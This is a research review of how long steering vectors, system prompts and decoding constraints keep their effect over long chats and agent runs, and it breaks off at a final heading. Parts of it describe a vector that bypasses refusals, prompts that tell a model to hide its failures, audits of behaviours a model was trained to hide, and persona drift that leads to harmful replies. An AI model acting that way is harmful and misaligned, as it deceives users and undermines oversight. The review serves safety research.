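# Does inference-time steering of language models persist over long agent runs?

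## The three controls and what it means for them to persist

Inference-time control changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without altering its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer can add a vector to the model's internal activations (a steering vector), put instructions at the start of its context (a system prompt), or block certain tokens before software picks the next one (a decoding constraint). All three cost far less than retraining, and a developer can change them from one request to the next.

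Much of the evidence about the three controls comes from short tests. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* that nearly all evaluations of steering use single-turn prompts, in which the model answers one question. Models now also work as agents, calling tools and acting on the results for long stretches without anyone reading the output as they go. Whether a control that shapes the first answer also shapes the two-hundredth action depends on how a model produces text.

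### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

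P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything before it, including the model's own output, so any change a control makes to the text becomes part of the input at every later point.

Inside the model, each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Later papers credit this description to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads the vector and adds two things to it, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with h for the vector and ℓ for the layer:

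h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward)

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Because layers only add to the vector, anything added from outside the model midway stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

The feed-forward block works on the current token alone. Attention moves information between tokens, since it can read every earlier position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The model computes a query vector for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. The match between query and key determines how much weight each token gets, and attention adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. The weights sum to one, so in a longer context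 more tokens share that total.

The keys and values of past tokens do not change as new tokens arrive, so software stores them in a KV cache. *Inside the Codex Agent Loop* (2026), a practitioner's guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes how this also works across requests. When a new prompt begins with the same text as an old one, the server skips the computation for the shared part. Re-encoding instead recomputes the whole transcript each time. Cached keys and values still reflect any steering vector that was active when the model computed them, while re-encoding recomputes them under whatever control is on at the time.

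### From one answer to an agent run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that makes a model into an agent. The model receives a prompt, reasons, and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Each cycle is a step, and the full record of outputs, calls and results is the trajectory. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the model's final reply, and warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. The number of turns therefore gives little idea of how long an agent has been running.

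Every step lengthens the prompt, and a long run can fill the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one call. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the conversation so far with a shorter list of items, a process called compaction.

### Where each control acts

| Control | Where it acts | How often | What a longer run changes |
|---|---|---|---|
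| Steering vector | Inside the model, on the residual stream at one or more layers | At every token | The activations it lands on |
| System prompt | At the start of the context, as text | Written once; attention must read it back at every token | How many other tokens compete for attention |
| Decoding constraint | Outside the model, on the candidate tokens | At every token | The text that the permitted tokens continue |

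Activation steering in its current form dates from 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another ("Love" minus "Hate") and added the difference at some positions of a new prompt. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged such differences over hundreds of prompt pairs and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. The position matters for persistence because a vector added only to the prompt affects later text through attention, as a system prompt does, while a vector added at every token is applied again each time.

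Steering is one addition, h′ = h + αv, where h is the model's activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual recipe as choosing a concept, computing its direction in activation space, and adding that direction at chosen layers during generation. Papers differ in which tokens they steer and how they set the strength. Herbster and colleagues tried both steering all tokens, including the prompt, and steering only the tokens the model generates. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the length of each token's activation, because those lengths vary a good deal between layers and models. With a fixed α, the vector is a larger relative push wherever activations are shorter. Even a push of constant relative size varies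 in its effect, which depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes.

A system prompt is text that the model's deployer places before the user's first message, such as "never delete a file without asking". In OpenAI's interface, each message has a role, and system messages take priority over developer messages, followed by user messages and then assistant messages. Models learn to follow system prompts in training, but the attention mechanism does not reserve a share of attention weight for them.

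A decoding constraint works on the output probabilities. At each token, a program outside the model checks the candidates against a rule, for instance the grammar of JSON, the data format in which many agents write tool calls. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. A forbidden token then cannot appear at step 1 or at step 1,000. Softer methods act at the same stage. Classifier-free guidance, which *DIAL* (2026) uses as a teacher for a steering method, computes the next-token distribution with and without an instruction and combines the two:

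p(α) ∝ p(without)^(1−α) × p(with)^α

At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and above 1 it strengthens the instruction's effect. It changes token probabilities without ruling out any token, so this report doesn't count it as a "decoding constraint".

Developers can combine controls. Panickssery and colleagues combined a system prompt with a steering vector in Llama 2 13B Chat and tested the model on multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. With neither control, the model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. The prompt alone raised that to 0.79, the vector alone to 0.83, and both together to 0.93. Steering did not always have the intended effect. Adding a sycophancy vector without a system prompt slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Each score is based on 50 questions and a single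 answer letter per question, so it measures only the very start of a run.

### Measuring persistence

To measure a later effect, an experimenter needs two sets of runs, one with the control and one without. Let C(t) be how often the target behaviour appears at step t with the control on, and U(t) how often it appears with the control off. The effect of the control at that step is the difference, and persistence is the later effect as a share of the first:

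E(t) = C(t) − U(t)

R(t) = E(t) / E(1)

An R(t) of 1 means the control has as much effect at step t as at the start, and 0 means it has no effect. Values above 1 mean the effect has grown, and negative values mean it has reversed.

In an invented example, a developer uses a steering vector to encourage a coding agent to ask before deleting files. At step 1 the steered agent asks 80% of the time and the unsteered agent 20%, so E(1) is 60 percentage points. Users object to deletions throughout the run, and by step 100, with those objections in its context, the unsteered agent asks 70% of the time. The steered agent asks 76% of the time, so E(100) is only 6 points and R(100) is 6/60 = 0.1. The control has lost nine tenths of its effect, and the transcript now accounts for most of the asking. Comparing the steered agent only with its own start would miss this loss, because its rate of asking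 has barely changed (76/80 = 0.95).

Looking only at the steered run can also make the effect seem less persistent than it is. If the steered rate had fallen to 60% and the unsteered rate to zero, a quarter of the effect would appear to be lost, even though R(100) would be exactly 1.

Uncontrolled models change over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues tracked repeated phrases in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct over conversations of 5 and 10 turns. Repetition rose even without steering, because a longer history leaves more text to repeat, so they plotted unsteered baselines turn by turn.

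An uncontrolled run that makes a good comparison is easy to get for a single response but harder to get for an agent. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran the same setup at α = 0 and always took the most probable token, so that only α could account for differences between outputs. In an agent run, once the first actions differ, the two runs face different files and tool results. One remedy is to fork the controlled run by copying its transcript at step t and continuing it once with the control on and once with it off. Comparing the two continuations isolates what the control does at that point. Comparing separate runs from the start also captures the control's indirect effect through the text it left in the context. A control could score well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

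Another weakness of R(t) is that it is a ratio, so small errors change it greatly when E(1) is near zero. Its value may also depend on the steering strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) examined the ratio of a vector's effect in an agent setting to its effect in chat. For a vector that bypasses refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, that ratio ranged from 0.87 to 2.6 across the strengths tested, so the vector had a stronger effect in the agent than in chat at some strengths and a weaker effect at others. R(t) compares two points in time instead of two settings, but it could vary with strength in the same way, so a value measured at a single strength should be treated with caution.

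### Four questions behind one number

We cannot tell from a low R(t) what caused it, and the text can be damaged even when R(t) is high. Studies often combine four questions that should be answered separately.

Whether a control is still on depends on the software, which can fail to apply it at many points in a long run. In Codex, compaction replaces the list of conversation items, but the base instructions and tool definitions are sent in separate fields of each request. A rule that the user typed at step 3 is part of the conversation, so it survives only if the compacted version keeps it. For steering, Pinto checked in code that his agents re-encoded the full transcript at every turn, which guaranteed that the vector acted on every turn alike.

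One measure of persistence is whether a control's signal still reaches later layers. For a steering vector, an experimenter can inject it at a middle layer and measure how much of it reaches the last one. Pinto reports that, across three model families, 0.83 to 1.16 times as much arrived in the agent setting as in chat. For a system prompt, the corresponding measure is how much later tokens still attend to it. The measure hardly applies to a decoding constraint, because the filter acts after the last layer.

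One test of persistence is whether the control still changes the model's behaviour. A signal can arrive nearly intact but affect behaviour differently, as Pinto found when he moved from chat to tool use.

Persistence also depends on whether the output stays coherent, meaning fluent, relevant and free of repetition. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts over 20-turn conversations. With their own method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, but the share that were also fluent fell from 93% to 80%. A study that scored only the concept would have reported a slight improvement. Herbster and colleagues avoid this problem by having a judge model score each reply separately for the target trait and for coherence.

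### A long run and a changed setting

A control can also fail at the first step of an agent run, before length matters. Developers mostly calibrate steering vectors on chat prompts, but an agent's prompt also contains tool definitions, format rules and, soon, tool results. Pinto compared two short prompts, a 44-token chat prompt and a 188-token prompt in the ReAct format, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls. For the refusal-bypassing vector on Qwen2.5-7B, the strength that produced half of the maximum effect fell from 17.0 with the chat prompt to 6.2 with the ReAct prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 4.8 to 5.9, though that increase is not statistically distinguishable from zero under a stricter fitting rule.

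Part of the change may begin as soon as tools appear in the prompt. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of refusal shifts when a tool is available, before anyone has asked the model to use it.

If a vector works well in chat but does little at step 200 of an agent run, the whole loss may have occurred at step 1. To find out, an experimenter has to compare chat with the agent's first step, which shows the effect of the setting, and the first step with the 200th, which shows the effect of length. R(t) covers only the second comparison, and only if the setting stays the same throughout the run. Bolin notes that MCP servers, external programs that supply tools to an agent, can change their list of tools mid-conversation, so a drop at step 120 could come from a new tool rather than from the 119 steps before it.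 Neither a 20-turn chat without tools nor a three-step task with them can stand in for a long agent run, because neither tests tools and length together.

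## Fixed steering vectors over many turns of conversation

A fixed steering vector is a single direction that a developer computes in advance and adds at the same layer for as long as the model runs. Researchers have tested such vectors in chats of ten and twenty turns and in single chains of reasoning a few thousand tokens long. In most of these tests, the vector kept steering the model as intended. The quality of the writing usually declined before the steering effect did, with the text becoming repetitive and, in the worst cases, ending in a loop.

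### Building the vector and setting its strength

Most fixed vectors are averages of activation differences between paired texts, the recipe that Panickssery and colleagues used on Llama 2. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, write it as

v = (1/N) × Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

where N is the number of pairs, x⁺ and x⁻ are the texts with and without the behaviour, and h is the activation at the chosen layer.

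Instead of adding αv with the same α everywhere, Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, scales the push to the activation's own length, as Xenos and colleagues do:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation and v̂ is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, so α = 0.1 adds a vector a tenth as long as the activation. If activations change in length during a long run, the added vector changes in proportion. The formula adds this vector even when the activation already points in the intended direction, so it can overshoot. Threshold-based methods add a check for this.

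Averaging over pairs leaves some unwanted content in the vector. If most examples of a concept happen to be about cooking, the vector partly encodes cooking, and the model gets a push toward cooking at every token for twenty turns. Xenos and colleagues designed their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, to filter this out. They compute the mean activation of each concept in a large set, take the mean of those means, and measure how far the target concept lies from it. Call that displacement δ. For each concept they also build a scatter matrix S, which records how strongly its activations spread around the common centre in every direction. They then compute

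A = S(target) − r × average of S(other concepts)

where r sets how heavily to penalise variation that the other concepts share. The leading eigenvectors of A are directions in which the target varies a lot and the others little. Projecting δ onto those directions gives the steering vector, and the rest of δ is discarded.

The test of the filter used vectors for ten concepts, built from data in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. Without the filter, the vectors pointed mostly along that topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85), and their score on a steering benchmark of single replies fell from 0.57 to 0.31. With the filter, the similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.54.

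### What a steered token leaves behind

Each token has its own residual stream, so adding a vector at 1,000 tokens does not add it 1,000 times to any one activation. Earlier additions can still affect later tokens through the keys and values in the KV cache and through the text the model has already written.

The cache route is limited by the number of layers, because influence through attention only moves up them. An activation altered at layer 20 can affect later tokens only above layer 20. Attention weights also sum to one, so a new token that reads a thousand cached values with the same offset picks up roughly that offset once. The text route has no such limit, because each chosen token enters again at the bottom layer. A phrase that has appeared several times also tends to become more likely to appear again. Damage that keeps growing over twenty turns therefore probably requires the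 text route, although altered keys could redirect attention and degrade the text early on.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, put more weight on accumulation inside the model. They argue that when a model is steered at every token, small changes compound across layers and time steps until they become "oversteering". They give this as the reason for a different design, but did not run an experiment that separates the effect of the cache from that of the text. Their method edits the stored keys and values of one token at the end of the prompt, once, at every layer, and does not intervene during generation. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.1% without steering, 84.6% with ordinary activation steering and 85.6% with the single edit. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the three scores were within a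 point of each other. A single stored edit can evidently change an answer, but final accuracy does not show how long the edit kept acting, because it could have changed only the opening sentence, which then influenced the rest of the answer.

Vitenko did isolate the cache's effect. Reasoning models often begin a paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and recheck their work. Vitenko's vector, added only at paragraph breaks, makes the model carry on instead. Vitenko took 789 answers that Qwen3-1.7B had written under this steering, 1.93 million tokens in all, and ran each through the model twice, once with the vector and once without. Because the text was identical, any difference in a token's probability had to come from the vector or its traces in the cache. Right after a steered break, the median change in probability was 793-fold. Everywhere else, where only the cache could carry an effect, the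 median ratio between the two runs' probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

That result applies only to sparse steering, as only about 1% of the tokens came right after a steered paragraph break. Vitenko cites work by Kang and colleagues (2026) in which edits at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns, and suggests that steering only at paragraph breaks may prevent this build-up. A 10% change in one token's probability is harmless, but the same bias repeated over 2,000 tokens may not be. Repeating Vitenko's replay on a conversation steered at every token would show how much the cache contributes in ordinary use.

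Other experiments show how much of a steering effect the generated text can carry by itself. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. A vector added after the last layer, too late to enter the cache, mainly made certain opening words more likely, such as "To" or "Step". Starting the answer with such a word instead of using the vector recovered a large part of the gain in Qwen and a smaller part in Llama. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered only the first generation step, and the model then reasoned step by step through the rest of its answer, even when the prompt discouraged it. Steering added little when the model was already reasoning.

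Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used a difference-of-means vector to make Gemma-2-9B-it write JSON without being asked. The vector worked 97.6% of the time, and every reply began with "fastjson". Supplying that word as text worked less well, so the vector must have done more than produce the first word.

### Twenty turns with Qwen3-8B

The longest chat test is the 20-turn one by Xenos and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its fall in fluency. Each method was tested in 30 conversations, six for each of five concepts, such as islands and geographical locations or negative reviews of art. The first user message was an ordinary request, and the other 19 were a fixed list of follow-up questions that made sense only given the earlier conversation. Replies were capped at 300 tokens, so the model wrote at most 6,000 tokens per conversation.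 A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a rating of at least 1 counted as a success. The table compares the average of the first three turns with that of the last three.

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered vector (their method) | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Plain difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
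| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No control | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With either vector, the concept appeared about as often at the end as at the start, but fluency fell. The prompt kept every reply fluent, but the concept appeared less often over time. After subtracting the uncontrolled model's 2%, the plain vector kept 98% of its effect on the concept (48/49) but only 24% of its effect on replies that were both on-concept and fluent (8/34). By this stricter measure, the filtered vector kept 86% and the prompt 78%.

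A third of the early replies with the plain vector were already not fluent. The team had chosen each method's strength on the first turn alone. A strength that barely keeps one reply fluent leaves no margin for the next nineteen, and a weaker setting might have lasted longer but expressed the concept less strongly. The result shows that filtering the vector helps a great deal when strength is tuned this way. It doesn't show how well a plain vector could do if it were tuned for the whole conversation.

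The filtered vector's lead over the system prompt at the end is less certain. The 90 replies behind each figure came from 30 conversations about five concepts on one model, and a lead of nine percentage points is a difference of about eight replies.

Xenos and colleagues write that the other vectors degraded under persistent KV caching, with the plain vector falling into repetition loops. They kept the steered cache from turn to turn, but report no comparison in which the model re-encoded earlier turns without the vector, which would have removed the vector's traces from the cache while keeping the repetitive text. The experiment therefore shows that steering at every token damaged the conversations, but not whether the damage carried over through the cache or through the text.

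### Steering against a model's own leanings

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between vectors and prompts when steering values. The team ran ten-turn conversations on Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, with another model playing the user. They tested two trade-offs: universalism (concern for others) against power, and self-direction against security. All three models leaned toward universalism and self-direction by default. After each reply, the team re-encoded the conversation without the vector's direct influence and measured values with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read them from activations.

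The table covers the conversations in which both the control and the user pushed toward the value the model did not favour. Drift is the change in the probe's score from the first turn to the tenth, and a negative number means movement toward the steered value. Coherence is scored from 0 to 100 and averaged over the ten turns.

| Model and steered value | Drift, user only | Drift, vector | Drift, prompt | Coherence, vector | Coherence, prompt |
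|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, power | +0.39 | −0.98 | +0.41 | 61 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, power | +0.18 | −0.13 | +1.15 | 85 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, power | −0.24 | −0.44 | +0.94 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen3-14B, security | −1.18 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 25 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, security | +0.09 | −0.48 | +1.25 | 29 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, security | +0.03 | −0.14 | +0.89 | 79 | 93 |

Five of the six cases drifted back toward the model's own preference with the prompt, and none did with the vector. For Qwen3-14B, the results are more mixed after subtracting the user-only runs. The model drifted away from power by almost the same amount with the prompt as in the user-only runs, so the prompt's own effect hardly changed. When the target was security, the user-only runs moved 1.18 points toward it while the runs with the vector barely moved, so most of the vector's initial advantage disappeared.

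The coherence scores also make the vector's steadiness less impressive. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops when steered toward security, and a stable probe score on looping text is of little use. The loops depended on the steering direction. Llama-3.1-8B stayed fairly coherent when steered toward power, but its coherence score was only about 24 when steered toward universalism, the value it already favoured. A developer who tests a vector in only one direction, or on a behaviour the model already tends toward, could easily miss the collapse.

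Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B to counteract harmful system prompts. With a fixed vector, the activations stayed far along the steering direction from turn to turn. When the system prompt told the model to be dismissive, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9, but it stayed below 5% when the prompt told the model to be dishonest.

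A longer context can also weaken steering itself. *DIAL* uses a trained adapter, which computes a new edit for each token, rather than a fixed vector, but its ten-turn test helps separate the possible causes. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept score fell from 1.55 at the first turn to 0.69 at the tenth. Over turns 2 to 10, it averaged 0.65 below the score for the same requests asked on their own, so the preceding conversation lowered the score, not the difficulty of the requests. When the adapter was retrained with unrelated earlier turns in half of its training examples, its overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. This version still steered every token, so accumulation in the cache did not stop it from working over ten turns. A fixed vector built from short texts may be similarly mismatched to long contexts, though the experiment did not test one.

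### Long chains of reasoning

Researchers can also look for fading within a single long answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B at every paragraph break on 120 questions, nearly all school maths, with a limit of 6,144 tokens per answer. Without steering, 16.0% of the first five paragraphs opened with an expression of doubt, rising to 46.8% of paragraphs 31 to 50. With steering, the share was 0.0% in both groups and never above 0.5% in between. A random vector of the same length had little effect. Repetition fell as the steered answers went on.

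The persistence ratio for the last group would be 2.9 (46.8/16.0), but only because the model had more doubt to remove later on. The vector removed practically all of it at every point. Steering also shortened the answers, so fewer reached a fiftieth paragraph, and the ones that did may be unusual. The count also relies on English marker words, and on harder competition problems the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of attempts. Its accuracy on those problems fell from 50% to 43%.

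Even so, this is the clearest case of a fixed vector keeping its effect without visible damage to the text. The added vector was large, with the same norm as the activation itself. The main difference from the chat tests is that Vitenko applied it only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3–5% of tokens. When Vitenko doubled the strength in Qwen3-235B-A22B, 39% of attempts ran to the token limit because the model got stuck in loops.

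### Less steering later on

If a vector mostly acts as a trigger, a developer can apply it strongly at the start and then withdraw it. Xie does this with a decaying strength:

α(t) = α × (1 / (1 + ωt))^k

Here t counts generated tokens from zero, ω sets the rate of decay and k its steepness. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, for example, the strength is 75 after one token and below 1 after eight. In Xie's maths experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the strength fell to 1 after about eight or nine tokens. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. At constant strength, they often made the model repeat a single word ("Since Since Since"). Xie wanted the vector to start a worked solution and the model to continue the remaining steps using what it had learned in training.

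Xie kept the strength constant for rules about format, such as writing JSON or using only lower-case letters. A lower-case rule applies throughout a text, as a rule against deleting files would throughout an agent run. A vector that fades to almost nothing after nine tokens can affect step 200 of that run only through the early text it influenced. A developer could restart the schedule at each turn, but that would bring back the repeated injections the schedule was meant to avoid. Xenos and colleagues suggest that decay might help in conversations longer than 20 turns, but they have not tested it.

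Lowering the strength throughout is simpler. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) added a vector during decoding to lengthen or shorten chains of reasoning. Fewer than 1% of outputs fell into loops at strengths up to 0.5, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point at strengths up to 0.4. Above 0.8, outputs still grew longer, but the extra text was no longer meaningful reasoning.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on AxBench, a benchmark covering thousands of concepts, stronger steering makes the concept more prominent but steadily reduces fluency and instruction following. The paper's method trains a network to compute a different change for each token. On Gemma-2-9B, it kept fluency high at strengths where fluency collapsed under three simpler methods. This suggests that applying the same change to every token causes part of the decline, though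 AxBench scores only single replies.

### The same vector on different inputs

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and still have the opposite effect on some inputs. Tan and colleagues documented this in 2024. According to Azizi and colleagues' summary of that work, difference-of-means vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs.

Azizi and colleagues attribute the reversals to the curvature of the model's response. They pick a word that signals the target behaviour, such as "I" at the start of a refusal, and compute the second derivatives of its negative log probability with respect to the steering vector. In a few "sharp" directions the curvature is extreme, so a tiny change to the vector changes the output sharply. The direction of that change depends on how the later layers process the particular text. Only 1–5% of a typical vector's squared length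 lies in these sharp directions. The team steered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with only the sharp part of the vector, on four behaviours at three layers each. The undesired word was more probable than the desired one on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition.

Their remedy is to subtract the sharp part:

v(cleaned) = v − Pv

where P projects onto the 15 sharpest directions. The cleaned vector typically has a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, and the two behave almost identically at the first generated token. Over completions of 80 to 150 tokens, however, the cleaned vector did better in all 25 conditions tested. A difference that was almost invisible at one token had become measurable within a paragraph or two, as one would expect if small errors feed back through the text.

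These were single prompts. In a conversation, every turn changes the activations that the vector is added to, so a vector that works on the opening message could have the opposite effect on a later one, even if nothing has accumulated over the turns between them.

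## Steering that responds to the model's current state

Steering with a fixed vector changes the activations at every token, even where the model already behaves as intended. Other methods read the activation first and intervene only when it falls outside a chosen range. In a long run, these methods should leave the model alone while it behaves well and correct it whenever it doesn't, whether at step 3 or step 300. They can only work if the same activation values still indicate the same behavior late in the run as when the developer chose the range.

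### Two correction rules

Herbster and colleagues compared a fixed vector with two rules of this kind. Both start from a token's projection, which is how far its activation h lies along the steering direction:

ρ = h · v̂

To find v̂, the team had the model answer training questions under two kinds of system prompt, one to elicit the desired behaviour and one to elicit the opposite. They averaged the activations over each reply and trained a logistic regression classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gives the direction v̂ and a threshold m, the projection at which it assigns both groups equal probability.

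The first rule moves any token below the threshold to a target projection s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂  if ρ < m

The second reflects the token across the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂  if ρ < m

At α = 1, the token lands as far above the threshold as it was below it. Neither rule changes a token already at or above m. The table shows where three tokens end up with a threshold of 0 and a target of 2, with a fixed push of 2 for comparison.

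| Projection before | Fixed push | Move to target | Reflect (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The token at −0.1 is just past the threshold. Reflection moves it only slightly, while the target rule moves it about as far as a fixed push would, so a badly placed threshold does more damage under the target rule.

The best settings pushed much harder than in this example. The target was s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of well-behaved replies. For honesty, the team used α = 36, so the target was 36 standard deviations above the mean. They computed σ from whole-reply averages, which vary less than the projections of single tokens, but the target probably still lies well beyond the normal range. For reflection, they used α = 4, which would move the example's token from −1 to 7.

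Such rules are attractive for long runs because they barely slow generation and can apply less steering as the run proceeds. Llama-3.3-70B took about 61 milliseconds to generate a token with or without them. Steering leaves traces in the cache, but these affect only higher layers, so the projection that the rule uses at its own layer depends only on the text so far. If steering produces an honest reply, the next reply starts from a more honest transcript and should need less correction.

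### Five and ten turns under a hostile system prompt

In the main tests, steering had to counteract system prompts that told Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own failures or to be dismissive towards upset users. A judge model scored single replies from 0 to 100:

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
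| Hostile prompt, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Hostile prompt, move to target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Hostile prompt, reflect | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

These scores come from steering every token, including those of the hostile prompt. When the team steered only the tokens the model generated, honesty reached just 38 to 42 and compassion 62. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from changing how the model encodes its instructions. With a KV cache, this encoding happens once, at the start of the run.

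The same settings were then used in longer conversations. In 20 honesty scenarios of 5 turns each, the model played an agent responsible for a failure, such as publishing a live access key. In each turn, a simulated user asked about one hidden aspect of the failure. Omissions counted as dishonesty. In 40 compassion conversations of 10 turns each, a second copy of the model played a distressed user.

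Over the five turns, all three methods restored honesty to nearly the level of the model with an honest prompt, and the replies stayed coherent. All three also restored compassion over ten turns, but coherence declined with the fixed vector and held steady with the two rules. The fixed vector produced the most repetition, the target rule produced less, and reflection produced the least. Activations were much closer to those of the well-behaved model under the two rules than under the fixed vector. Under the rules, they also moved closer as the conversation went on, which would be expected if the rules had less to correct. Qwen3.6-27B also held the desired traits more steadily with steering than without it.

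The fixed vector kept its effect on honesty and compassion too, so reading the model's state before steering improved only the quality of the text. Ten turns without tools may be too short to reveal other advantages.

Herbster and colleagues also tried the honesty vector in *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors have to deceive the other players, the crewmates. They steered only the impostors. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with reflection. Unlike in the scripted conversations, the model has its own reason to lie in the game, over many turns. However, the win rate covers whole games, so it may not show whether the effect weakened during play.

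The team left the fixed vector out of this test so that a general loss of ability could not explain the result. However, the target rule reduced Llama's ability much more than reflection did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Llama's score under honesty steering fell from 82 to 79 with reflection but to 66 with the target rule. The crewmates' 95% win rate may therefore be partly due to impostors playing badly. Lost ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because steering also raised the crewmates' win rate well above the baseline on Qwen3.6-27B, where the target rule lowered the MMLU score by less than one point.

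In two shorter tests, the rules again matched or beat the alternatives. MASK is a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. The honesty score rose from 54% to 81% with the target rule, 76% with reflection and 77% with the fixed vector. In AuditBench, an investigator agent tries to uncover a behaviour that a model has been trained to hide. The agent succeeded in 83–91% of cases when it had the rules as a tool, and in 42–44% without steering.

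### The Assistant Axis

A developer of a general-purpose agent may not know in advance which bad behaviour to steer against. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general direction, one that tracks how far a model has moved from its default persona, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be.

They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle or a ghost, using five different system prompts per role. A judge model filtered out replies that did not play the part. The team averaged the activations for each role, did the same for replies in the default persona, and subtracted:

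v = mean(default replies) − mean(role vectors)

This direction is called the Assistant Axis. It points in roughly the same direction as the main axis along which the roles differ (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer). Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie at one end, near the default persona, and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other.

The team then tracked the projection through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each of four subjects. Coding and writing conversations stayed near the default persona. In all three models, the projection fell much further in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

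Length alone does not seem to drive this drift. The content of the latest user message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but it hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. The movement was reversible. In one conversation, Qwen's projection dropped after a prompt cast it as a broker of inside information. The projection returned to the normal range after a series of ordinary how-to questions, and the model then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. These conversations included no tool output, whereas most new text in an agent run comes from tools rather than a user.

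A low projection goes with worse behaviour. The team opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of role and harmless question, then asked something harmful on the second turn. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the default persona (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though the two roles are about equally far from the default.

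### Does coding keep a model near its default?

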